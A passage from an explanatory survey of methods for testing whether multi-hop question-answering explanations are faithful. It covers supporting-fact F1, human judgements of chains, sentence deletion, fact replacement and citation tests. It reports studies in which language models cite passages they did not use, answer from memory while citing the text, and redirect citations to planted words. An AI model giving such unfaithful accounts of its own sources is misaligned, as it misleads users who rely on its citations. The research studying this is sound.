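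A chain of sentences 1, 2 and 5 almost proves the answer, while a chain of sentences 3, 4 and 5 never mentions Malfunkshun. Yet both have an F1 of 0.75, because each contains three of the five marked sentences and nothing else (P = 1, R = 3/5).

*R4C* (2019), a benchmark that uses the same example, requires systems to give a derivation as well as an answer, because finding supporting facts accurately doesn't fully prove that a system can reason. A model can also use shortcuts to find many of the sentences marked as supporting facts, without connecting them.

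The score has a further problem when the answer and the supporting facts come from separate parts of a network. Schuff, Adel and Vu (2020) examined the outputs of two such systems in *F1 is Not Enough! Models and Evaluation Towards User-Centered Explainable Question Answering*. Some answers came from sentences that the system didn't display, and some displayed sentences had nothing to do with the answer. For example, a system correctly gives the area of the desert around the town of Ghanzi as 900,000 km². It displays one sentence that places Ghanzi in the Kalahari and another about the size of Ghanzi, but omits the one that gives the area of the Kalahari. Its supporting-fact F1 is 0.5, even though a reader can't check the answer from the displayed sentences. The F1 can also be zero when a system displays exactly the sentence that led to its wrong answer, because annotators marked sentences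 only for the correct answer.

Schuff and colleagues then showed 40 people the answers and supporting facts for 25 questions. Each person saw the output of one of three models, or the annotations, and judged whether the answers were right. The models' ranking by joint F1 was the exact reverse of their ranking by how often people judged correctly. The model whose answers people judged most accurately had a supporting-fact F1 of 75.6, compared with 79.3 for the model whose answers they judged least accurately. This is weak evidence against F1 in general, since two rankings of three models will be exact opposites by chance one time in six.

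*Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (Schuff, Adel and colleagues, 2022) reports a larger study with 75 crowd workers and 15 systems. Ten systems came from HotpotQA's public leaderboard, and the researchers made the other five from the annotations, for instance by pairing correct answers with random sentences. Most correlations between the automatic scores and the workers' ratings were below 0.5. Joint F1, which determines the leaderboard ranking, also correlated less with the ratings among later submissions than among earlier ones. The researchers suggest that the score became less informative once developers optimised for it. This is plausible, but ten real systems spread over several years are too few to establish a trend.

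The workers also rated how well each explanation helped them understand how the model had reached its answer, although they could not know how it had done so. One wrote "I see why the model thought it" after reading only the output. Such ratings measure an explanation's plausibility, even when people are asked about the model.

### Answering from the chain

Chen and colleagues tested their chains by having people answer questions using them. They picked 50 HotpotQA questions at random and prepared three sets of evidence for each: the shortest-path oracle chain, the chain from their extractor, and the annotated supporting facts. Three crowd workers answered each question and rated their confidence. For each question and set of evidence, the researchers kept only the answer that shared the most words with the reference answer, along with that worker's confidence rating.

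The table gives the number of questions at each level of confidence, with answer F1 in brackets. The last column is the average over all 50 questions, weighted by group size.

| Evidence | Quite confident | Somewhat confident | Not confident | F1, all 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle chain | 34 (77.7) | 7 (68.6) | 9 (70.6) | 75.1 |
| Extracted chain | 37 (81.1) | 7 (64.2) | 6 (50.0) | 75.0 |
| Annotated facts | 33 (78.8) | 12 (60.0) | 5 (88.0) | 75.2 |

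Readers were quite confident on 37 of the 50 questions with the extracted chains and on 33 with the annotated facts, and these answers were slightly better with the extracted chains. But a difference of four questions is small, and over all 50 questions readers scored almost the same with each of the three sets of evidence. Confidence was also an unreliable guide to accuracy, since the highest F1 in the table was for five answers that readers gave without confidence. Chen and colleagues take the results as further evidence that systems may not need human-annotated supporting facts.

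Keeping the best of three answers makes this conclusion less secure. Chen and colleagues did this to exclude workers who had misunderstood the question, but it also excludes workers whom the chain did not help. A chain counts as a success even if only one reader in three can work out the answer. The rule also makes differences between sets of evidence look smaller. If readers working independently get a question right 50% of the time with one set and 70% with another, the best of three will be right about 88% and 97% of the time, so a gap of 20 points shrinks to less than ten.

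The study also had no group that answered without evidence, so its results don't show how much the chains helped. Some workers may have already known an answer. In their 2020 study, Schuff and colleagues asked participants whether they had known each answer beforehand and excluded the responses where they had. Workers may also have guessed from the question. If three people guess at random on a yes-or-no question, at least one will be right seven times out of eight. A group given irrelevant sentences would also have been useful. When Jain and colleagues included random stretches of text in their test of FRESH, people did nearly as well with them as with the system's extracts.

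### Judging whether the answer follows

Jhamtani and Clark asked people directly whether chains were valid. Their dataset, eQASC, covers 9,980 multiple-choice science questions, with up to ten two-sentence chains for each correct answer. Three crowd workers saw each chain with its question and answer and decided whether the two facts together made a reasonable chain of reasoning. For example, they might accept a chain explaining that rivers flowing over rocks form soil because rivers erode the rocks and eroding rocks form soil.

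Jhamtani and Clark counted about 26% of chains as valid, but this share depends on their counting rules. They didn't count a chain as valid if a worker judged that one of its two facts was enough by itself, even though two sentences together entail anything that either entails alone. They also counted chains without a majority as invalid. Pairs of workers agreed on 74% of yes-or-no judgements, compared with roughly 60% expected if they had labelled at random with the same proportions of yes and no.

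Some of the disagreement probably comes from the standard workers were given. The instructions accept the chain "earthquakes are very deadly, and an earthquake causes the ground to shake" as a good reason to answer that shaking ground is very deadly. This doesn't strictly follow, because earthquakes might kill in some other way. Yet the instructions treat a chain about snow leopards' fur protecting them in winter as incomplete, because it doesn't state that winter is cold. The workers also saw the correct answer before they judged, which may have made weak chains look better.

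Jhamtani and Clark used the judgements to train a classifier. BERT reads the two facts and the conclusion, and a small network on top of it outputs the probability that the chain is valid. Training raises this probability for chains that people accepted and lowers it for the others. They scored the classifier in several ways, including:

- **AUC**, the probability that a randomly chosen valid chain scores higher than a randomly chosen invalid one (0.5 is chance).
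- **Precision at 1**, the share of questions for which the top-ranked chain is valid. It can't exceed 0.76 here, because 24% of the questions have no valid chain among their candidates.

| Ranking method | F1 | AUC | Precision at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search engine's own score | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.47 |
| Rise in a question-answering model's probability | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| Classifier trained on human judgements | 0.64 | 0.87 | 0.55 |

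When a valid chain was available, the classifier ranked one first about 72% of the time. It was also sensitive to wording. Replacing "metamorphosis" with "transformation" throughout a chain about tadpoles changed the classifier's probability by 0.21, although the reasoning stayed the same.

The middle row matters most for faithfulness. Its method ranks chains by how much they raise a question-answering model's probability for the correct answer, and over all chains this had almost no relation to which ones people judged valid. Jhamtani and Clark suggest that the model couldn't single out one chain because all the candidates were partly relevant. Comparing chains across questions may also be unfair to this method, since the probability can't rise much when it is already high without the chain. Still, the result gives no reason to assume that the chains people accept are the ones that affect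 a model's answer.

### Sound steps that don't support the answer

Checking a longer chain one step at a time can miss a failure of the chain as a whole. In *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient*, Chu, Damm and colleagues (2026) studied the numbered reasoning steps that language models write before answering. In one example, Qwen3-8B, a model from Alibaba, was asked which film, "Please Give" or "Moonstruck", has the director who was born first. It correctly wrote that Norman Jewison directed "Moonstruck" and was born in 1926, that Nicole Holofcener directed "Please Give" and was born in 1960, and that Jewison was therefore born first, but then answered "Please Give".

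Chu and colleagues sampled 1,300 questions from HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue. Two screeners kept the 866 whose accompanying text established the reference answer as the only correct one. Three models answered each question, giving 2,598 responses. Two annotators judged every response in stages. They checked the steps against the text and the question before they saw the model's answer, and saw the reference answer only at the end. They disagreed on nearly a third of the responses, and another annotator settled those disagreements.

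In 313 responses, the steps were either directed at something other than what the question asked or failed to establish the model's answer. Every step was sound in 145 of these (46%). Of those, 51 had the wrong target, 25 stopped short of the correct answer, and 69 established the correct answer, but the model then gave a different one, as in the "Moonstruck" case. Such failures made up under 6% of all responses.

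Automatic checkers that compare claims with the evidence rarely detect these cases. With thresholds that wrongly flagged at most 5% of the reliable responses, the best of three checkers caught 11% of the 145 cases, compared with 41% of the responses that contained an unsound step. A separate check of whether the steps establish the answer caught 57% of the cases where the model reached the right conclusion but then gave a different answer.

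The annotations show that the answer in the "Moonstruck" response doesn't follow from the model's steps, but they don't show why. The model may have ignored the steps, or it may have used them and confused "born first" with "born last" at the end.

The screening removed a third of the sampled questions, including 345 of the 600 from MuSiQue, most often because the evidence was missing a link or the question was ambiguous. This also affects supporting-fact scores, because a system that selects every annotated passage for such a question gets a perfect score even though those passages may not establish the answer.

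### The right passage without the right fact

Mo, Mo and Zhu (2026), in *Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering*, looked for this problem at each hop. Their system uses OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini to split a question into sub-questions and retrieves three passages for each. The same model, used separately and without access to the expected answer, then judges whether the passages gathered so far contain enough to answer the sub-question. For example, a passage that names Trey Parker as a creator of "South Park" isn't enough to answer where Parker was born. On 200 examples, the judge agreed with human annotation 92% of the time, and most of its errors came from being too strict.

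In 1,962 of 6,401 hops from MuSiQue, the system did not retrieve the annotated passage. In another 1,749, it retrieved the passage, but the judge found the necessary fact absent. Mo and colleagues call these 1,749 cases extraction failures and report that they make up 47% of all failures. A score based on retrieving the right passage would count all the extraction failures as successes.

The share depends heavily on how one decides whether the right passage was present. The 47% figure counts passages accumulated over the hops. Under a stricter criterion that matches passages hop by hop, Mo and colleagues find only 598 such failures, about 18% of the hops that the judge considered unanswerable. The problem appears under both criteria, but "nearly half" is an upper estimate.

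Retrieving again and reranking the results raised accuracy by 25 points when the right passage had been missing. Extra retrieval made almost no difference when the passage was present but lacked the needed fact. Mo and colleagues also searched the collection for other passages containing the intermediate answer, and in 97.7% of the MuSiQue cases none of them stated the fact.

Searching the retrieved text for the answer's words is a poor substitute for judging whether the text answers the question. The text contained the intermediate answer at 59.8% of hops, but the judge considered only 49.1% of hops answerable. Chen and colleagues' figures for how often a chain contains the answer may likewise overstate how often the chain supports it.

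### The same scores for a different model

Schuff and colleagues (2022) imagine a system with an explanation that is both faithful and convincing. If someone keeps the explanation but replaces the system with one that reaches its decisions differently, the explanation is just as convincing as before but no longer faithful.

The same substitution works against all three ways of scoring a chain, because none of them depends on the answer model. Overlap depends on the chain and the annotations, confidence on the chain and the reader, and validity on the chain, the question and the answer. Two systems that output the same chain and answer therefore get the same scores, however differently they work.

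Suppose a system displays all five sentences about Andrew Wood and answers "Malfunkshun". Its supporting-fact F1 is 1, the answer follows from the sentences, and a reader could use them to answer with confidence. But the answer model may have learned about Wood's career in training and not used the chain at all.

Suppose another model simply answers questions about bands with the first band in the text that the question doesn't name. It also answers "Malfunkshun", and an accurate explanation would be sentence 1 alone, which has an F1 of only 0.33. Readers would rightly object that this is a poor reason for the answer, because the title of a Malfunkshun album doesn't show who died before the release of "Apple". But a developer could still learn from it that the model is likely to fail when the paragraphs come in a different order.

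Real chains with mistakes may be faithful in the same way. In 199 of the responses that Chu and colleagues examined, the answer was wrong but followed from the written steps. Some of these chains may accurately record how the model went wrong, but the annotations can't show whether they do.

### Checking the answer itself

Human judgement of a chain is most useful for deciding whether to believe the answer. If sentences 1, 2 and 5 come from a source the reader trusts, they justify "Malfunkshun" even if the model guessed. Validity is the right standard for this purpose, because overlap requires annotations, which nobody has for a new question, and a confident reader can be wrong.

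In a 2020 study by Schuff and colleagues, people decided whether to accept answers from an ordinary model and two modified ones. The first modified model discarded the sentences it hadn't selected before it located the answer. The second was trained with an extra penalty meant to tie its answers to its supporting facts. People accepted wrong answers about 9% less often with the first than with the ordinary model, and about 6% less often with the second.

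If a chain fails the check, the answer may still be correct. Chu and colleagues found 28 correct answers whose steps didn't address the question or didn't establish the answer. In 255 questions from the study by Mo and colleagues, a classifier flagged three hops as lacking the necessary fact, yet the system still answered 39% of those questions correctly. Some of the flags were mistakes, but the model probably also used facts from its training. A reader who finds no valid chain doesn't yet have a justification for the answer, but would need other evidence to reject it.

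## Removing sentences to test whether the answer depends on them

To test whether a model's answer depends on certain sentences, researchers remove them, run the model again and compare the answers. If the model still answers correctly when the text lacks a necessary fact, it must have reached the answer some other way.

### Five runs of the same question

A thorough test of one chain needs five kinds of run:

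1. The model answers from the full text.
2. The model answers from the chain alone. If the answer stays the same, the chain is sufficient.
3. The model answers from the text without the chain. If the answer changes, the chain as a whole is necessary.
4. The model answers with one sentence of the chain missing, and the experimenter puts that sentence back before removing the next. These runs show which sentences are necessary individually.
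5. As a control, the model answers from the text without some unrelated passage of the same length. If the answer changes here too, the damage may come from deleting text and not from losing the chain.

Suppose a model gives "Chief of Protocol" these probabilities in the Corliss Archer example:

| Input | Probability |
|---|---|
| All ten paragraphs | 0.90 |
| Sentences 1 to 3 only | 0.85 |
| Everything except sentences 1 to 3 | 0.20 |
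| Everything except sentence 1 | 0.88 |
| Everything except sentence 3 | 0.25 |
| Everything except unrelated text as long as sentences 1 to 3 | 0.89 |

Removing the chain does far more harm than removing unrelated text, so the answer depends on the chain. Nearly all of the effect comes from sentence 3. The paragraph about the sequel may have made up for the loss of sentence 1.

In a system with hard selection, the answer model reads only the extracted chain, so the chain is sufficient by design. Deleting a sentence from the source text tests the whole system, because the extractor may select a substitute. To test only the answer model, the experimenter can delete the sentence from the chain after selection.

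### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

*ERASER* turned the second and third runs into two standard scores. Let p(x) be the probability that the model gives its original answer when it reads the text x, and let r be the chain:

comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without r)

sufficiency = p(x) − p(r)

In the example, comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70 and sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05. A faithful chain should have high comprehensiveness and, despite its name, low sufficiency, because sufficiency measures how much confidence the model loses when it has only the chain. Either score can be negative. Negative comprehensiveness means that the model became more confident without the chain.

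The benchmark uses these scores for methods that rate the importance of every word. It removes or keeps the highest-rated 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words and averages the results. The table shows results for one BERT-based model on MultiRC. The second column shows how well each method's ratings agree with the words annotators marked.

| How words get their ratings | Agreement with people | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
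|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.244 | 0.036 | 0.052 |
| Gradients | 0.224 | 0.077 | 0.064 |
| LIME | 0.208 | 0.213 | −0.079 |
| At random | 0.186 | 0.029 | 0.081 |

Attention weights agree most with people, but removing the words with the highest weights affects the model little more than removing random words does. Of the three real methods, LIME agrees least with people but does best on the other two scores. LIME has an advantage on those scores because it rates words by altering the input many times and recording how the output changes, which is close to what the scores measure.

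The two scores can also disagree. Suppose a text states Temple's post in two places, and only one sentence connects her to the film. A chain consisting of one of the two statements has excellent sufficiency because the model can answer from it, but its comprehensiveness is near zero because the other statement remains. A chain consisting of the film sentence may have the opposite pattern, because the model can't answer from it alone but becomes much less certain without it. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that the two scores can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They conclude that the choice of score is not neutral and that evaluators have to justify it by what the explanation is for. Sufficiency seems more relevant to someone who wants to know whether the displayed text could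 have produced the answer, and comprehensiveness to an auditor who suspects that the system also relied on something else.

Adding the scores together hides such disagreements. The reward that Chuang and colleagues use to train citations is the sum of a necessity score and a sufficiency score, both measured in logarithms. The log probability given the full text is added in one score and subtracted in the other, so it cancels out, and the reward doesn't measure how confident the model was in the run that the citation is supposed to explain.

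Running the model on the chain alone can also make a chain seem sufficient when it omits some of the evidence that determines the answer. *Learning What Matters* (2026) reports that when most of the evidence is hidden, a model often copies the only value left.

### The Behavioral Necessity Rate

Tao, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *REALHOP*, apply one-at-a-time deletion to whole datasets. They start with the questions that a model answers correctly from the full text. For each question, they delete the evidence for one hop, run the model again, restore the evidence and go on to the next hop. A deletion is fatal if the model no longer gives the correct answer. The Behavioral Necessity Rate, or BNR, is the average share of fatal deletions:

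BNR = (1/N) Σᵢ (fatal deletions for question i / deletions tried for question i)

Here N is the number of questions that the model first answered correctly. Suppose there are four such questions:

| Question | Deletions tried | Fatal deletions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 0.50 |
| B | 3 | 0 | 0.00 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 1.00 |
| D | 4 | 1 | 0.25 |

The BNR is (0.50 + 0 + 1 + 0.25) / 4 = 43.75%. Pooling all 11 deletions would give 4/11, or about 36%, because questions with more hops would count for more.

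Tao and colleagues audited three models from 2026: DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Max. They used 790 questions from MuSiQue and 300 from each of the other datasets, and told the models to output only the answer. On MuSiQue, each deletion removes one supporting paragraph. On HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, it removes only the marked sentences from one paragraph. The control removes a similar amount of background text. The last two rows are for datasets whose builders added false chains to existing questions to mislead models.

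| Dataset | BNR | Accuracy, full text | Accuracy, control | Accuracy, one hop deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 27.4% | 87.4% | 87.3% | 65.4% |
| HotpotQA | 16.6% | 81.2% | 81.5% | 69.7% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 17.0% | 88.6% | 89.1% | 74.5% |
| FalseCoTQA | 43.5% | 63.8% | 59.9% | 36.3% |
| Plausible Distractors | 48.9% | 87.8% | 86.4% | 44.8% |

On the first three datasets, the control leaves accuracy almost unchanged, so the losses come from missing evidence. A few correct answers still disappear under the control (2% to 3% on MuSiQue), which suggests that a small part of the 27.4% is noise.

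The HotpotQA result is too low to be explained only by models skipping the first hop. Each question has marked sentences in two paragraphs. If deleting the first hop never made the answer wrong and deleting the second always did, the BNR would be 50%. It was 16.6%, so deleting the second hop can have made the answer wrong in at most about a third of cases. The models therefore often kept the right answer after losing the sentences that annotators had marked as containing it or, on comparison questions, half of the facts to compare.

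Deleting text can be informative even when nobody has marked the evidence. For each of 100 questions in LongBench v2, a set of multiple-choice questions on long documents, Tao and colleagues three times removed a random stretch covering 20% of the text. An answer that depended on one place in the text would have about a 51% chance (0.8³) of surviving all three removals. Between 75% and 82% of the initially correct answers survived, so many of them probably didn't depend on a single place, although a model can also pick the right option by luck.

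### Why an answer survives

A surviving answer has at least three possible explanations, and they have different implications for faithfulness.

Deleting a sentence can fail to reveal that the model used it if the text repeats the same information elsewhere. If two paragraphs state that Temple was Chief of Protocol, deleting either one leaves the answer unchanged. The model may have used the deleted paragraph in the original run and the other one afterwards. If so, a chain that cites the deleted paragraph was faithful. Deleting both paragraphs at once would reveal the dependence. Deleting the whole chain accounts for repetition within the chain, but not for copies elsewhere in the text.

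The model may know the answer from training. This casts more doubt on whether the chain explains the answer, because the model may have ignored the chain in the original run too. But it may also have read the answer from the text in that run and relied on memory only once the sentences were removed.

The model may also have guessed from the remaining text. If a question compares the directors of two films and one director's name has been deleted, a guess is right half the time. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) summarises earlier work in which large models tended to answer instead of abstaining when the supplied text was insufficient, so such guesses are likely to be common. We can learn very little from them about the original run, because the model had no need to guess when it had the full text.

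For these reasons, a BNR of 27.4% means that the models could answer without nearly three-quarters of the evidence, though they may still have used it. A fatal deletion is more informative, at least when the control is harmless, because it shows that the answer depended on something in the deleted text.

### Rebuilding the questions

Tao and colleagues then rebuilt the 790 MuSiQue questions to close off these escape routes. In their illustration, the question asks where a manuscript by a man's son is on display, and they make three changes:

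- They replace the people, works and places with invented ones, so that Alan Reed becomes Evan Hale and North Museum becomes Harbor Museum. The model can't recall an answer that didn't exist before.
- They split some facts in two. One sentence lists the manuscript "Winter Letters" under entry E7 of a catalogue, and another gives Harbor Museum as the place where entry E7 is on display.
- They add complete competing paths. Evan Hale's nephew also wrote a manuscript, "Cedar Pages", and it is on display at West Museum. Picking the only museum in the text no longer works, and the model has to use the word "son".

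On the rebuilt questions, the average BNR for the same three models is 94.4%, while their accuracy on the full text fell from 86–89% to 68.5–83.5%. The change in which questions they got right doesn't explain the rise in BNR, because the rise is about as large among questions that a model answered correctly in both versions. The models kept 90% to 93% of their correct answers after control deletions, compared with about 6% after deletions of evidence, so the new texts did not become fragile in general.

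An experiment on 73 of the questions gives a rough idea of which changes mattered:

| Version | Accuracy, full text | BNR |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.9% | 23.3% |
| Rewritten evidence, no competing paths | 93.0% | 57.9% |
| With the looser kind of competing path | 89.8% | 85.2% |
| With the stricter kind | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| With both kinds | 82.8% | 91.3% |

Rewriting the evidence more than doubles the BNR, which suggests that the models had often relied on memory or repeated facts. The rewriting both invents names and splits facts, so the table doesn't separate their effects. In the second row, the models can't know the answers from training, but about 42% of deletions still leave the answer unchanged. In most of these cases, the models presumably guessed whichever candidate remained, since most such cases disappear when competing candidates are added.

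These results show that dataset designers can make a correct answer depend on every supporting passage. The correct answers are also unlikely to be luck, because a model that couldn't tell the paths apart would often have chosen the endpoint of a competing path. When the models answered wrongly from the full text, about two-thirds of their answers were such endpoints.

The 94.4% figure, however, applies only to these questions and doesn't show how the same models reach their answers on the original ones. Competing paths also make a deletion more likely to cause a wrong answer, because a model that loses the right path can follow a plausible wrong one. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that the BNR measures whether an answer survives a deletion and can't establish whether the model used a hop internally. A model could also need every passage without using one to interpret another, so that possibility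 has to be tested separately.

The audit deleted evidence that annotators or the dataset's builders had marked, and the models displayed no chain. A model's BNR, whether high or low, therefore doesn't show whether its own explanation is faithful. Testing an explanation requires deleting what the model itself displayed or cited.

### Deleting what the model cited

*ProvenAI* (2026) describes such a test on a HotpotQA question about whether Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. The model correctly answered yes and cited exactly the two documents that the annotators had marked, which would give its citations a perfect F1. But when the experimenters removed each of the ten retrieved documents in turn, removing one of the two cited documents had little effect, while removing any one of seven uncited documents changed the answer or the set of citations. Several of the uncited documents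 were about other American filmmakers, which may have made "yes" more likely. This is a single example, and a change in the citations alone counted as influence, so it shows only that citations can match the annotations perfectly even when the pattern of influence is very different.

In *Why Neighborhoods Matter*, Terrenzi, von Zastrow and Ayvaz (2026) tested more questions and included a control. Their agents explore a graph of people, films and other entities built from 2WikiMultiHopQA, visit about eleven entities, and cite about two of them. The researchers kept only the 25 questions that the language model could not answer without any text. They removed the cited entities and ran each agent again from the start. In other runs, they removed a random set of entities of the same size or kept only the cited entities. The second agent in the table has to submit its evidence before it may answer,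 and the third may cite only entities it has visited.

| Agent | Full graph | Cited entities removed | Random removal | Only cited entities kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76% | 36% | 84% | 68% |
| Evidence first | 80% | 32% | 76% | 28% |
| Cites only what it visited | 72% | 40% | 80% | 24% |

Of the 19 questions that the ordinary agent first answered correctly, it still got 6 right without the cited entities, compared with 18 when randomly chosen entities were removed instead, so the citations clearly matter. With only 25 questions, each one is worth four percentage points, but these gaps are too large for that to change the conclusion much.

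Accuracy in the last column is low for the two stricter agents, and Terrenzi and colleagues conclude that citations leave out context the answers depend on. In another run, they kept the whole graph but blocked the text attached to uncited entities. Accuracy was then 60% for the evidence-first agent and 64% for the third one, well above the 28% and 24% in the table. This suggests that much of the loss came from removing the connections the agents use to navigate the graph, and that the uncited text mattered less. An explanation that omits those connections is incomplete, but a reader who wants to know which facts support the answer may not need them.

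### Whether shortened texts are a fair test

The collapse of the stricter agents on a bare graph illustrates a general objection to deletion. A model learns from complete inputs, so removing part of an input may make the model fail for reasons unrelated to the missing evidence.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) give an example from image recognition in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Their network correctly identified 76.7% of intact photographs, but only 0.5% when they blanked out 90% of the pixels at random. A new network trained on photographs with the same damage identified 63.5%. Most of the information needed was still in the pictures, but the original network couldn't use it in that form.

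Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) put the objection differently in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. They point out that, for a given trained model, the cause of a change in the output is clear, because the experimenter changed only the input. People expect an explanation to reflect what the model has learned to treat as evidence, but on inputs unlike anything in training, a network's behaviour depends heavily on chance factors such as its random starting weights. A sentence may then look important only because this network happens to react badly to its absence.

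**Matched controls** are the easiest way to test whether shortening the text changes the answer by itself. If the answer stays the same when unrelated text of the same length is removed, shortening as such is not the problem. The controls of Tao and colleagues pass this check on the standard datasets. This is unsurprising, because a text missing one paragraph is still ordinary prose, unlike a photograph missing 90% of its pixels, which no longer looks ordinary. But deletions of the same length can still differ in other ways. Deleting sentence 2 of the Corliss Archer chain leaves the "she" of sentence 3 without a name to refer to, whereas deleting a self-contained background sentence leaves no such gap. Controls also help little when the model is run on the chain alone, because nearly the whole text is missing.

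Retraining removes the objection more thoroughly. Hooker and colleagues remove the supposedly important features from every training and test example, then train a new model on what remains. If the new model does much worse, the features held information it couldn't get elsewhere. They checked the method on artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative, using the worst possible ranking, which put the useless features first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they removed the useless features, so the ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy held until they had removed all 12 useless features and began removing the informative ones.

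The equivalent for chains would be to train a new answer model on texts without their chains. But this would test the new model, not the one whose answers need explaining. If the new model could learn the same fact from another paragraph, the original would look independent of sentence 3 even if it relied on it entirely. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) points out that a retrained model can also learn to infer the answer from the pattern of what is missing, the same kind of leak as in selectors that encode the answer in their choice of words. Retraining also takes a lot of compute, since every setting needs a new model. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) considers retraining one of the more defensible tests but notes that researchers have used it only at small scale.

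Hase and colleagues train the model once on both full and shortened inputs. For every training example, they add a copy that keeps between 5% and 50% of its words, chosen at random, with the same correct label. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average across six datasets, and the resulting model can be used for any number of deletion tests. Its comprehensiveness scores were much lower. On MultiRC, the best extract found by random search scored 35.3 points with the ordinary model and 22.2 with the new one. On another dataset, the drop was 24 points. Hase and colleagues take this as evidence that unfamiliar inputs had inflated the scores. That is probably part of the explanation, but a model trained on shortened inputs may also learn to do without evidence that the ordinary model used.

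How the experimenter removes text also matters. With ordinary models, Hase and colleagues found that hiding words from the attention mechanism or replacing them with BERT's mask symbol did less damage than most alternatives. Brinner and Zarrieß's *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025) uses padding symbols. A model learns to ignore these because they fill up short inputs whatever the answer is. But padding normally comes at the end of a text, so a sentence of padding in the middle is still somewhat unusual.

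Even a deletion score that looks reasonable needs checking against cases where the right result is known. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), a study of written reasoning, one necessity score based on masking clearly separated two test models but ranked them in the wrong order.

### Replacing a fact instead of deleting it

Replacing the answer in the text, instead of removing sentences, keeps the text at its normal length and tests whether the model takes its answer from the text or from memory. If every mention of "Chief of Protocol" becomes "Secretary of Labor", a model that uses the text should give the new post, while one that relies on memory should give the old one.

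Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, apply this test to answers with citations. They take a date or other number that appears in both the answer and the retrieved passages, change it throughout the passages and ask the question again. If the new answer keeps the original value, they count the claim as coming from memory. They discard cases in which the answer contains neither value. In the main test, 1.2% of claims from the smallest model, with half a billion parameters, came from memory, compared with 13.3% for a 14-billion-parameter model of the same family. Llama-3.1-8B, from another family, had the highest rate, 15.7%. For the four larger models, between 89% and 100% of the claims from memory carried a citation, about the same as for claims from the text, so a citation gives almost no indication of whether the model used the source.

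Checking the cited passage doesn't help much either. An automatic checker that judged whether the passages supported each claim did no better than chance at identifying claims made from memory. It seems to have missed the contradiction between these claims and the passages. Abbas and colleagues instead explain that a model answering from memory cites a passage that agrees with its answer. That can happen in ordinary use, but it can't explain this result, because they had removed the original value from every passage. In a closer look at one model, none of the 35 claims from memory cited a passage containing the right number.

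The same experiment also tested deletion. Abbas and colleagues removed one passage at a time, measured how much a claim's probability fell, and used the drop to judge whether the claim came from the text or from the model's memory. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, this method scored between 0.54 and 0.67 across six models. They argue that deletion removes support for every possible answer at once, and that the model can still produce the same value from another passage or from memory, whereas replacement makes the text and memory disagree.

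A model can know an answer without using that knowledge. One 7-billion-parameter model could give the original value without any text for 220 of the claims, but after the replacement it followed the edited passage for 191 of them. Terrenzi and colleagues excluded every question a model could answer without the text. This makes surviving answers easier to interpret, but it also discards many cases in which the model would have relied on the text.

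Replacement also has problems. At first, Abbas and colleagues changed the body of each passage but not its title, so an article called "2016 Summer Olympics" might give the year as 2029. Models that copied the year from the title appeared to be using memory, and correcting this roughly halved the measured rates. The rates also rose with the size of the change. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the share of claims from memory was 4.6% when the false date was two to five years off, 8.2% at 18 to 40 years and 16.3% at 120 to 200 years. A model may have good reason not to rely on a text that puts a modern event in the wrong century, so an implausible replacement brings back the problem of unfamiliar input. In about a quarter of its cases, the 14-billion-parameter model reported the false value, gave the true one and flagged the source as apparently wrong.

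Replacing the final answer tests only the last hop of a reasoning chain. A model that gives the new post has used sentence 3, but it may not have used the sentence about the film.

### Moving a citation with a few words

A model can use one passage for its answer and cite another. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) treats a citation as faithful only if the cited document causally influenced the statement. Researchers call it post-rationalization when a model chooses an answer first and then looks for something to cite.

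*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) introduced a test that adds a statement from the model's answer to an unrelated document and runs the model again. The model cited that document in 116 of 936 cases (12%).

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, add a control without the planted words. In one example of this control, a model correctly answers that Heath Ledger played the Joker in "The Dark Knight" and cites the article on Ledger. When they copy four words of this answer into a plot summary of a Batman television episode, the model gives the same answer but cites the episode, although the article on Ledger is still available.

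With a 7-billion-parameter model, citations moved to the altered passage for 14.0% and 14.8% of claims on two datasets drawn from Wikipedia, 9.1% on a third and 2.9% on one drawn from the web. The control rate was zero. Another version of the test planted words in a passage that the answer already cited for a different statement. The model then cited that passage somewhere in its answer in 79% to 90% of cases, compared with 100% without the planted words.

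Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents trained from the same model with rewards for correct answers. The agents' rates were mostly close to the original model's, and one agent's were slightly higher. The experiment was large enough to detect a change of about seven points, so it rules out a large improvement but not a small one.

They describe roughly one citation in seven on the Wikipedia-based data as unfaithful. The result supports the narrower claim that a few matching words are enough to redirect that many citations. In the Joker example, the model may well have used the article on Ledger in both runs and then chosen its citation by matching words. If so, the original citation would have pointed to the right source, although the model chose it by an unreliable method.

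## Testing whether the model connects the sentences

Deleting sentences can show that a model needs them, but a model may need two sentences without using one to interpret the other, which researchers call disconnected reasoning. In the Corliss Archer chain, the model is supposed to use sentence 1 to identify whose government post to look for. A model could instead find a sentence about Corliss Archer and, separately, a sentence about a woman in government, and still display the same chain and give the same answer.

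### Answering from one paragraph

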